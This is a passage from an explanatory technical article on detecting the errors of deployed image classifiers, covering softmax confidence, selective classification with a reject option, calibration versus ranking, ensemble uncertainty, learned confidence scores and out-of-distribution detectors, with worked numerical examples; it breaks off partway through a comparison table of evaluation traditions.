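# Detecting the failures of deployed classifiers: uncertainty, learned confidence, distribution shift and how to evaluate them together

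## What does it mean to detect a deployed classifier's failures?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object or a tissue slide to "tumour" or "no tumour". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, and all of them get some inputs wrong. Failure detection means trying to flag wrong predictions as they happen, when nobody yet knows the correct answer, so that a person or a slower system can take over. It usually uses a confidence score, a number that comes with each prediction and should be high when the prediction is right and low when it is wrong.

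Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned that classifiers often fail silently, giving badly wrong answers with high confidence. Their example was a diagnosis model that never flags the difficult cases a doctor ought to see. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, begin with a similar concern: deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors pass directly to the next step.

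### From an input to a decision

A neural classifier reaches its label in a few steps. Most of the network turns the input into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarizes it (768 numbers in one common image model). A last linear layer turns the features into logits, one raw score per class, which can take any value. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, with $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$:

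$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability. Suppose a classifier with three classes, ape, bear and wolf, gives an input the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The label is "ape", and its probability, 0.844, is the simplest confidence score available. This highest class probability is the softmax baseline, abbreviated MSP or MSR.

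The formula doesn't guarantee that a prediction with a probability of 0.844 is 84% likely to be right. The exponential magnifies small differences between logits. The probabilities must also add up to one over the classes the network was trained on, which leaves no probability for "none of these". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

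A score becomes useful once someone sets a threshold. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, describe the whole system as a classifier $m$, a scoring function $g$ and a threshold $\tau$, which combine in a single rule:

$$g(x) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \text{predict the label } m(x), \qquad g(x) < \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \text{reject the input } x.$$

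The score $g(x)$ can be any number that tends to be lower for errors, including one computed from the softmax. The rule also applies to models other than neural networks. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces work on models that may abstain back to 1970. A rejected input very often goes to a human expert, though this depends on the setting.

To judge such a system, researchers run it on test data whose correct labels they know. Each prediction then has a failure label: 1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right. A silent failure is a prediction with failure label 1 and a score at or above the threshold, so the system accepts it and nobody looks again. Here is an invented test on 100 images:

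| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Rejected | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the prediction, here 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions, 4 out of 80, or 5%. Without the option to reject, the error rate would have been 10%. However, a person now has to look at the 20 rejected images, 14 of which the classifier had labelled correctly.

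Real counts look similar. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. Using a score that measures how spread out the softmax probabilities are, the system accepted 84.82% of the images, and 2.05% of those predictions were wrong, which works out to 174 silent failures. The 1,518 rejected images included the other 534 errors and 984 correct predictions. These results come from one training run of one network, tested on clean images much like its training data, which is about the easiest version of the task.

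Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, selective risk as well. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to balance them, which are to fix the highest tolerable risk and maximize coverage, or to fix the coverage and minimize risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the first approach on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting a prediction as right if the true class was among the network's top five.

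### Prevention and detection

One way to reduce silent failures is prevention, which means building a classifier that makes fewer errors, including on inputs that differ from its training data (the field calls this robustness). The other is detection, which means catching the errors that remain. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) treats the two as successive tasks with one goal. In the table above, prevention would reduce the total of 10 wrong predictions, while detection would move some of the 4 accepted errors into the rejected row.

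A classifier's accuracy limits how well detection can work. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines this limit using a perfect score, one that ranks every correct prediction above every incorrect one. With such a score, a classifier of accuracy $a$ can accept a share $a$ of all inputs without error. At any higher coverage $c$, the system must accept some errors, and its accuracy on accepted inputs is $a/c$. For example, with 90% accuracy, the selective risk is zero at 90% coverage and about 5.3% at 95% coverage. A real score always falls short of this limit, so a system can be improved either by using a better score to get closer to the limit or by using a better classifier to raise it.

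Hendrickx and colleagues give reasons to doubt that more training can eliminate a classifier's errors and make detection unnecessary. In some regions the classes overlap because the input lacks the information that would separate them, and more examples of the same kind do not supply it. The chosen type of model may also be too simple to represent the true boundary between classes, however much data it gets. A more flexible model can help, but it takes more computation to train and tends to need more data. Also, no training set contains every situation the classifier will meet.

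In practice, the two tasks are harder to separate, because some scoring methods change how the classifier trains and therefore which errors it makes.

### Where the errors come from

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the sources of failure with a hypothetical classifier that has learned to tell apes from bears. It may misclassify a photograph very similar to its training photographs, either because the photograph doesn't show enough of the animal or because the network fitted that part of the data poorly.

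Under a covariate shift, the input looks different from the training data, but its correct label is still one of the known classes. Corruption is the simplest case, since a blurred or noisy photograph of an ape still shows an ape. In a sub-class shift, the picture may be sharp but show a variety of ape that was absent from the training data. In one example from *BREEDS* (2020), a benchmark for sub-class shifts, a classifier learns the class "arachnid" from harvestmen, barn spiders, scorpions and black widows, and then has to recognize wolf spiders, ticks and tarantulas as arachnids. Jaeger and colleagues also count changes of place or season as sub-class shift, such as medical images from another hospital's scanner, because a known class appears in a new form.

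In a new-class shift, the input belongs to none of the classes the classifier can predict. If the ape-or-bear classifier is given a picture of a meerkat or a house number, both of its possible answers are wrong, so the failure label is 1 whatever it predicts. Jaeger and colleagues call the meerkat a near case, because it is still an animal and only the species is new, and the house number a far case, because the whole context has changed. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the everyday example of a selfie uploaded to a food classifier, which should reject it instead of naming a dish. They note that most models are trained under a "closed-world" assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption often fails in deployment.

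What counts as success depends on the kind of shift. A classifier may still label an unfamiliar variety of ape "ape", in which case the prediction is right and a good score should accept it. A good score should never accept a prediction for a meerkat. So the inputs that are unlike the training data overlap with the inputs the classifier gets wrong, but the two groups are not the same.

Distribution shift makes errors harder to prevent and also harder to detect. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with increasingly severe corruption, and on cancer-detection slides from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. As the corruption grew, accuracy on the accepted inputs fell further below the level achievable with a score that perfectly separated errors from correct predictions. The change of hospital also produced a gap.

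### Ranking and calibration

People ask two different things of a confidence score, and much confusion in this field comes from running them together.

Calibration concerns whether the number means what it appears to mean. Guo and colleagues explain it with 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8: if the scores are calibrated, about 80 of those predictions are right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration requires

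$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Guo and colleagues found that a small five-layer network of an older design was well calibrated on CIFAR-100, a harder, 100-class version of CIFAR-10. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

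Ranking concerns only whether right predictions get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can be well calibrated but rank badly, or rank well but be badly calibrated. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.9, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which predictions to reject. If every right prediction instead scores 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50, the scores are poor estimates of the probability of being right, but a threshold between the two values catches every error.

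The predict-or-reject rule depends on how the confidence scores rank predictions. Jaeger and colleagues point out that one can choose the threshold on a set of labelled examples to meet a practical requirement, such as "reject only 20% of cases", without reading the scores as probabilities. They tested this with a learned confidence score on CIFAR-100, using a threshold chosen to keep the risk at 15%. The risk stayed within that limit on new images of the same kind but began to exceed it as the images became more corrupted. Calibration matters when a person has to interpret the score itself, as a doctor might.

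A correction can therefore improve calibration without improving detection. If it preserves the order of the scores, the system accepts exactly the same predictions as before at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, the most popular correction, divides all the logits by one constant $T$ before the softmax, which can change the order only when there are more than two classes. For example, an input with logits 2, 0 and −10 has a highest probability of 0.88, and one with logits 2.5, 0 and 0 has a highest probability of 0.86. With $T = 0.5$ these become 0.982 and 0.987, so the second input now ranks above the first. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge this effect but find it small. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration and left the distance to a perfect score largely unchanged. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which studies networks that label every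 pixel of an image, reports that temperature scaling made one method's calibration error slightly worse, from 0.035 to 0.043, while the measure of ranking stayed at 0.722.

The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of right predictions that the system accepts against the share of wrong ones that it accepts, as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if three right predictions score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong ones score 0.85 and 0.40, the right prediction scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

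An AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, so its meaning depends on which groups are compared. The failure AUROC measures how well the score separates right predictions from wrong ones, which is different from how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's results show why a misleading probability can still be a useful score. On CIFAR-10, their network's wrong predictions had an average softmax probability of 80%, which would not warn a reader that they were wrong. But the right predictions scored higher still, so the failure AUROC was 93%, and 87% on the harder CIFAR-100.

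Since then researchers have developed three broad kinds of score: estimates of the model's uncertainty, scores that a network learns specifically to detect failures, and measures of how unlike the training data an input is. They have evaluated these scores in four separate traditions (misclassification detection, selective classification, predictive uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection). The tests differ so much that a good result in one tradition is weak evidence of how a method would perform in another.

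## How do the separate research lines score confidence?

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is older than the neural networks that now use it. Jaeger and colleagues trace it to a 1957 paper on character recognition by C. K. Chow, thirteen years before the work with which Hendrickx and colleagues begin their history. The reject option, as researchers call it, rests on a comparison of costs. Suppose that a wrong label costs 1 and that a rejection costs $d$, because somebody then has to read the character. If the most likely class has probability $p$, accepting it costs $1-p$ on average. Accepting is therefore at least as cheap as rejecting when

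$$1 - p \le d, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge 1 - d.$$

With $d = 0.2$, the system should accept any label that is at least 80% likely to be right. If $p$ is the true probability of the class given the input, no other score can improve on this rule. However, a neural network only estimates $p$, and its softmax output can be far too high. Most of the scores below are attempts to correct or replace this estimate.

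### One baseline, two tasks

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the softmax baseline to predict whether a classifier's output is wrong and whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Both tests used the same score but different labels. In the error test, they labeled each prediction as right or wrong. In the other test, they mixed familiar inputs with inputs from elsewhere and labeled each one only by its source.

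For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the baseline separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, close to the 93% it reached for detecting the classifier's errors. The gap was wider on text, where a classifier trained on posts from 15 newsgroups had an AUROC of 89% for detecting its own errors but only 75% for separating those posts from posts in five newsgroups left out of training. The same score could therefore detect both errors and inputs unlike the training data, though not equally well, and Hendrycks and Gimpel invited others to improve on it at either task.

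Researchers mostly studied one question or the other. According to Yang and colleagues, the term "out-of-distribution detection" first appeared in 2017. The field then developed alongside four closely related ones (anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection), with little exchange among them. Work on errors became known as misclassification detection. Researchers in selective classification continued to study the reject option, and another group tried to improve the probabilities themselves, which they called predictive uncertainty quantification.

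Recent papers still defend the division. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) call misclassification and out-of-distribution detection "fundamentally distinct challenges" in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*. They point out that errors on familiar inputs often lie close to the boundary between two known classes, whereas an out-of-distribution input is novel or irrelevant. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) add in *FailSAE* that an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong prediction. Both points are fair descriptions of the tasks, but a score designed for one task can still be tried on the other, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did from the start.

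### Estimating uncertainty

The simplest uncertainty score needs nothing beyond the softmax. Predictive entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. Because high entropy means an uncertain prediction, the confidence score is negative entropy. With two classes, this score ranks inputs exactly as the softmax baseline does, but with three the rankings can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum, so the baseline scores them equally, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

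A single set of probabilities doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process that produces the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the network's limited knowledge of how inputs relate to labels. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a small photograph of an animal in an ambiguous pose, whose reference labels are split between dog and cat. More training data would not settle that case, but it would probably help with slides from a new hospital's scanner, where the uncertainty comes from something the network could learn.

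To estimate its ignorance, researchers compare several networks that fit the training data about equally well. If the networks disagree about an input, the training data did not determine the answer. There are two common ways to get such a collection:

- A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, which researchers train separately from different random starting weights.
- Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at every step. Engineers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input many times (50 in the experiments of Jaeger and colleagues), so that each run uses a slightly different network.

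An ensemble multiplies the cost of training, and both methods multiply the cost of each prediction. Either way, the result is a list of $T$ sets of probabilities, $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(T)}$, with average $\bar{p}$. The highest value in $\bar{p}$ can serve as a softmax baseline for the whole collection. Three other scores are in common use:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{predictive entropy}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(p^{(t)}\big)}_{\text{expected entropy}} \qquad \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(p^{(t)}\big)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

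Predictive entropy is meant to capture the total uncertainty, expected entropy the aleatoric part and mutual information the epistemic part. A classifier that has to choose between ape and bear shows the intention:

| Probabilities of (ape, bear) | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run gives (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half the runs give (0.99, 0.01), half give (0.01, 0.99) | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

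The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both rows. In the upper row, every run gives the two classes about equal probability, which indicates that the picture is ambiguous. In the lower row, each run puts nearly all the probability on one class, but the runs differ on which class, so mutual information is high.

Experiments support this division less than the formulas suggest. Jaeger and colleagues reasoned that expected entropy should do best on familiar data and mutual information on new classes, where uncertainty should come mainly from the model's lack of knowledge. Expected entropy did generally do better on familiar data, but mutual information did not do better than expected entropy under distribution shift. They concluded that the two scores could not be distinguished by the kind of uncertainty each is supposed to measure.

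One possible reason is that the networks in an ensemble are too similar. Wang and colleagues argue that the members of an ordinary ensemble differ only because of randomness in training, such as their starting weights. Disagreement among the members shows how sensitive the training procedure is to that randomness, but little about what would happen if the data changed.

Their alternative, CreDRO, makes the members differ on purpose. It sorts each training batch of images by loss, a penalty for how badly the network predicts an image's label. It then trains each member on a different share of the batch, taking the images with the highest losses first. With five members and the default setting, the members train on the hardest 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100% of each batch. The hard images stand in for minority groups that might be more common after deployment. Mislabelled images also have high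 losses and could spoil the selection, so Wang and colleagues tested CreDRO with 10% and then 20% of the training labels corrupted. It still detected unfamiliar images better than an ensemble that weighted images at random.

At prediction time, CreDRO records the lowest and highest probability that any of its networks gives to each class, for example 0.6 to 0.9 for "ape". All the probability distributions that stay within these intervals form a credal set, the set of distributions that the system treats as plausible. A numerical search then finds the highest and lowest entropy in the set, and the score is the difference between them. If all the networks agree, the set contains only one distribution and the score is zero, even if they all predict 50:50. The search adds computing time. In a timing test on CIFAR-10 with five networks, running the networks took about 1.9 seconds and computing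 the uncertainties took 116 seconds.

### Learning confidence from right and wrong answers

Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, so it cannot distinguish a confident error from a confident correct prediction when both produce the same sharp peak. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, along with a similar one to the softmax baseline, which uses the largest probability as its score and therefore tends to be high for errors too.

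They propose the true class probability instead, which is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. In the earlier example, the classifier gave ape, bear and wolf probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the animal is an ape, the true class probability is 0.844, the same as the softmax baseline. If it is a bear, the true class probability is 0.114, but the baseline is still 0.844.

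With $K$ classes, two facts follow directly:

- If the true class has a probability above $1/2$, the prediction is right, because no other class can have as much.
- If the true class has a probability below $1/K$, the prediction is wrong. The average over all classes is $1/K$, so some other class must have more.

When the true class probability lies between 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and 1/2, the prediction can be right or wrong. That range runs from 0.33 to 0.5 with three classes but from 0.001 to 0.5 with a thousand. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found that the values for right and wrong predictions overlapped very little within this range. They also considered dividing the true class probability by the highest probability, which gives exactly 1 for every right prediction and less than 1 for every wrong one, but they expected this target to be harder to learn.

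Of course, nobody knows the true class of a new input. Corbière and colleagues therefore train a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the true class probability from the image:

1. They train the classifier as usual and then freeze it, so that its predictions cannot change.
2. They run it on labelled training images and note the probability $c^*$ that it gives to each correct label.
3. They attach a small network of five layers to the classifier's features. Its last step is a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its output is the estimate $\hat{c}$.
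4. They train the small network to minimize the average of $(\hat{c} - c^*)^2$.
5. They copy the layers that compute the features and fine-tune the copy for estimating confidence, while the classifier keeps the original layers.

On a new image, the classifier supplies the label and ConfidNet supplies the score. ConfidNet can be small, since *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on it, reports that making it deeper left the results unchanged. However, the two guarantees apply to the true class probability, not to ConfidNet's estimate of it. If ConfidNet can't distinguish an error from a typical correct prediction, $\hat{c}$ will be high and the error will go undetected.

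DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, train the classifier and its confidence score together. They compare this to an exam in which a student may ask for hints in exchange for a small deduction in marks. A sensible student asks for hints only on questions they would otherwise get wrong, so the number of hints shows how unsure they were.

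In the network, an extra branch beside the last layer outputs a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the hint mixes the correct answer into the prediction:

$$p'_k = c\,p_k + (1-c)\,y_k$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With $c = 1$ the prediction stands as it is, and with $c = 0$ the correct answer replaces it entirely. The loss has one term for the adjusted prediction and one that charges for the hint:

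$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p'_{\text{true}} - \lambda \ln c$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and an image's true class has a probability of 0.3. Without a hint, the loss is $-\ln 0.3$, or 1.20. With $c = 0.71$, the adjusted probability rises to 0.5 and the total loss falls to 1.03. For a second image, whose true class already has a probability of 0.9, the same hint would raise the loss from 0.11 to 0.41. Training therefore pushes $c$ down for the first image and up for the second.

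Minimizing the loss for a single image gives the best value of $c$ in general, with $p$ for the probability of the true class:

$$c = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p)}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, hints reduce the total loss only when $p$ is below one half. The best confidence for a training image therefore depends on the true class probability, the quantity that ConfidNet estimates. After training there are no labels or hints, and the branch outputs $c$ from the image alone.

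The basic recipe did not work reliably, so DeVries and Taylor added three corrections. The branch tended to drift towards $c = 1$ for every input, so they continually adjusted $\lambda$ to keep the average penalty for hints near a fixed budget. They also offered hints only half the time, because some networks relied on them instead of learning difficult distinctions. Finally, large networks learned to classify every training image correctly, which left the branch no errors to learn from, and it began to give low confidence to easy images. DeVries and Taylor cropped, flipped and partly masked the training images to keep some of them difficult. Any score learned from a classifier's own mistakes risks a shortage of training errors, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer of them.

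DeVries and Taylor wrote that networks often fail to recognize when their predictions may be wrong, but they tested their method on detecting images from other datasets. Their method so became part of the out-of-distribution literature, while ConfidNet became part of the misclassification literature.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, came from selective classification and took their loss function from betting. A gambler at a horse race divides a stake among the horses and may keep part of it in reserve. If the winning horse pays $o$ for each unit bet, the gambler ends with $o$ times the amount on the winner, plus the reserve. Liu and colleagues give a classifier with $m$ classes one additional output for the reserve, which the softmax treats like any other class, and minimize

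$$-\ln\big(o\,p_{\text{true}} + p_{m+1}\big).$$

Suppose $o = 2$ and the network puts 0.8 on ape and 0.1 each on bear and wolf, with no reserve. The stake grows to 1.6 if the animal is an ape and shrinks to 0.2 if it is a bear. If the network instead puts 0.5 on ape, 0.1 on each of the others and 0.3 in reserve, the stake becomes 1.3 for an ape and 0.5 for a bear. The logarithm penalizes large losses heavily, so a reserve helps on images that the network often misclassifies and hurts on images that it nearly always classifies correctly. The size of the reserve, $p_{m+1}$, therefore indicates doubt, and its negative can serve as the confidence score.

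The payoff has to lie between 1 and $m$. A payoff below 1 would return less than the stake on every bet, so the network should reserve everything. If the payoff were above $m$, the network could guarantee a profit by spreading its stake equally over all the classes, and it should never reserve anything. Within those limits, a lower payoff makes the network reserve more. The loss contains no coverage target, so one trained network can be used at any coverage, whereas SelectiveNet, an earlier method, had to be retrained for each one.

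### Failure predictors for vision-language models

More recent work adds learned scores to vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the specific classes. CLIP, the best-known example, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar embeddings (lists of numbers, much like the feature vectors of an ordinary classifier). To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, so the softmax baseline applies directly.

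So does its weakness. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, show a photograph of an American Eskimo dog that the model labels "Siberian husky" with high confidence. They argue that a failure predictor should see which other classes were available, because a husky is an easy answer when the alternatives are vehicles and a risky one when they include similar dogs. ViLU combines three embeddings: that of the image, $v$; that of the predicted class's phrase, $t_{\hat{c}}$; and a weighted mixture of the phrases for all the classes, $z^{\alpha}$, with weights that depend on the image. A small network $g$ turns them into a probability of failure:

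$$u(x) = \sigma\big(g([v,\; t_{\hat{c}},\; z^{\alpha}])\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The training target is simply 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Corbière and colleagues had also tried such a target before settling on the true class probability, which is the exponential of the negative classification loss. Lafon and colleagues object that predicting a loss makes little sense for a model like CLIP, whose original training loss may be unknown to whoever is using it, and in their experiments the right-or-wrong target did better. To make up for the scarcity of errors, ViLU gives them more weight in training. When the model gets 90% of a batch right, an error counts about 2.3 times as much as a correct prediction.

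Other groups have built on ViLU. *LATA* (2026) uses a frozen copy in medical imaging, where ViLU's failure probability helps determine how many possible labels the system should report. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the class descriptions. It generates artificial image features and trains the descriptions to move away from them, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

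A failure probability doesn't show why a prediction might be wrong. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) scores an image against concepts people can understand, but it needs a list of these concepts for every class. FailSAE, by Ma and colleagues, avoids the list by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that expands each embedding into 49,152 numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number corresponds to a recognizable concept. FailSAE keeps the 300 largest numbers, and a five-layer network uses them to predict one of four outcomes: a correct prediction, an error on an ordinary image, an error on an out-of-distribution image or an error caused by an adversarial attack (a deliberate change to the image meant to fool the model).

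When the three kinds of error count as one, FailSAE has a failure AUROC of 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 81.4% on ImageNet. However, its "out-of-distribution" images are ordinary photographs with added noise, blur, spatter or altered colours, so the test covers covariate shift but not new classes. Ma and colleagues also built the training and test sets in much the same way. The figures are therefore little guide to how well the predictor detects kinds of failure that were absent from its training set.

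TrustVLM, by Dong and colleagues, needs no training. For each class, it averages the embeddings of 16 example images to form a prototype. Its confidence score is the softmax baseline plus the similarity between the new image and the prototype of the predicted class. The researchers noticed that some classes are easier to separate by comparing images with images than with text. For "dog" and "seaplane", the gap in similarity was 0.13 with text and 0.29 with images. If the model labels a dog "seaplane", the photograph will usually be unlike the seaplane prototype, which lowers the score.

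### Measuring unfamiliarity

Many out-of-distribution detectors also rely on comparison with stored examples. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) sorts scores by the part of the network they use. Some use the logits or the softmax, and others use the features.

The maximum logit score is the largest logit, $\max_k z_k$. It is meant to retain the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the softmax baseline depends only on the differences between logits. Supporters of the maximum logit argue that the level matters because an unfamiliar image may provide little evidence for any class.

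The energy score uses all the logits. Energy is low for familiar inputs by convention, so its negative serves as the confidence score:

$$-E(x) = \ln \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

This is a smooth version of the maximum, always slightly above the largest logit. The three scores are closely connected. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\ln p_{\max} = \max_k z_k - \ln\sum_k \exp(z_k),$$

so the logarithm of the softmax baseline is the maximum logit minus the negative energy. Anything that raises both of them equally disappears from the baseline.

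Suppose the classifier gives image A the logits from the earlier example, 4 for ape, 2 for bear and 1 for wolf, and gives image B the logits 8, 7 and 1 for the same classes. It labels both images "ape".

| | Image A (4, 2, 1) | Image B (8, 7, 1) | Which image gets the higher confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.84 | 0.73 | A |
| Negative predictive entropy | −0.52 | −0.59 | A |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 8 | B |
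| Negative energy | 4.17 | 8.31 | B |

Image B contains strong evidence for an ape and almost as much for a bear. Image A contains weaker evidence, but that evidence favours the ape more clearly. If the system may accept only one image, the softmax baseline selects A and the maximum logit selects B. The softmax baseline correctly rejects B if B is a bear that resembles an ape, while the maximum logit correctly rejects A if A is a meerkat with few features the network recognizes. Some later methods combine two scores because of cases like these.

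Scores based on features ask how far the new input lies from the training data. For the Mahalanobis distance, one computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class on the training images, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary around those averages. With $h$ for the new input's features, the confidence score is

$$-\min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c).$$

The matrix adjusts for some features varying more than others. In the simplest case, where features vary independently, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the squared distance if that feature has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, but only 1 if its standard deviation is 3. The formula assumes that every class forms a cloud of the same shape around its average, which is truer for some networks than for others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier write that the score was unstable on ImageNet until later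 researchers rescaled the features.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about shape. It keeps the features of the training images and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest one, $h_{(k)}$:

$$-\lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Users often scale the feature vectors to length 1 first, so that only their direction counts. Choosing a $k$ above 1 prevents a single odd training image from making an unfamiliar input seem familiar. But the system has to store the features and search them for every new input.

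Neither formula uses the label the classifier has chosen. A photograph of a bear that looks like an ape may lie close to many training images of both animals, and so get a high score even when the classifier labels it wrongly. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) therefore describes feature-based scores as aimed at detecting unfamiliar inputs more than errors.

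Distance can also be used to detect classification errors. The Trust Score, which Corbière and colleagues compared with ConfidNet, divides the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class. A ratio below 1 means that some other class is closer than the predicted one. Corbière and colleagues object that the search takes a lot of computation and that distances become less informative when feature vectors are long. Both criticisms apply to nearest-neighbour detectors in general.

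### One number per prediction

For all their differences in origin, the methods deliver the same kind of output. Each can supply the score $g(x)$ in the predict-or-reject rule, once the sign is such that higher means more trustworthy:

| Method | What it uses | Score $g(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | probabilities from one run | highest probability |
| Predictive entropy | probabilities from one run or many | negative entropy |
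| Mutual information | probabilities from many runs or networks | negative mutual information |
| CreDRO | probabilities from an ensemble | lowest minus highest entropy in the credal set |
| ConfidNet | features | estimated true class probability |
| Confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor | features | output $c$ |
| Deep Gamblers | an additional output | negative reserve |
| ViLU | embeddings of the image and the class texts | one minus the failure probability |
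| Maximum logit, energy | logits | largest logit, negative energy |
| Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour | features and training data | negative distance |

The scores have different scales. A reserve lies between 0 and 1, whereas a squared distance may run into the thousands. But the rule uses only the ranking, so the scores can still be compared. The same is true of methods outside these families. Kalita and Singh, for instance, study a score computed by slightly altering an image in six ways, such as rotating or blurring it. The score combines how often the label stays the same with how much the confidence changes. It needs 8 to 15 times the computation of a single run, but it is also a single number, so they could compare it directly with the softmax baseline.

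Jaeger and colleagues conclude that any function meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions is a legitimate competitor, whatever it was designed to detect. They also note that nobody had compared ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and the confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor with one another before, despite their strong similarities.

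## Why can the lines' published results not be compared?

Every method produces one number per prediction, but each tradition evaluates these numbers with its own test, and the tests measure different things. Readers therefore cannot find the best method by comparing published results. The table draws on the analysis by Jaeger and colleagues.

| Tradition | What the test looks for | Usual test data | Usual metric | What it shuts out |
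|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | wrong predictions | familiar inputs | failure AUROC, or the area under a precision-recall curve | methods that change the classifier's predictions |
| Selective classification | wrong predictions among the accepted ones | familiar inputs | selective risk at a few chosen levels of coverage | no method |
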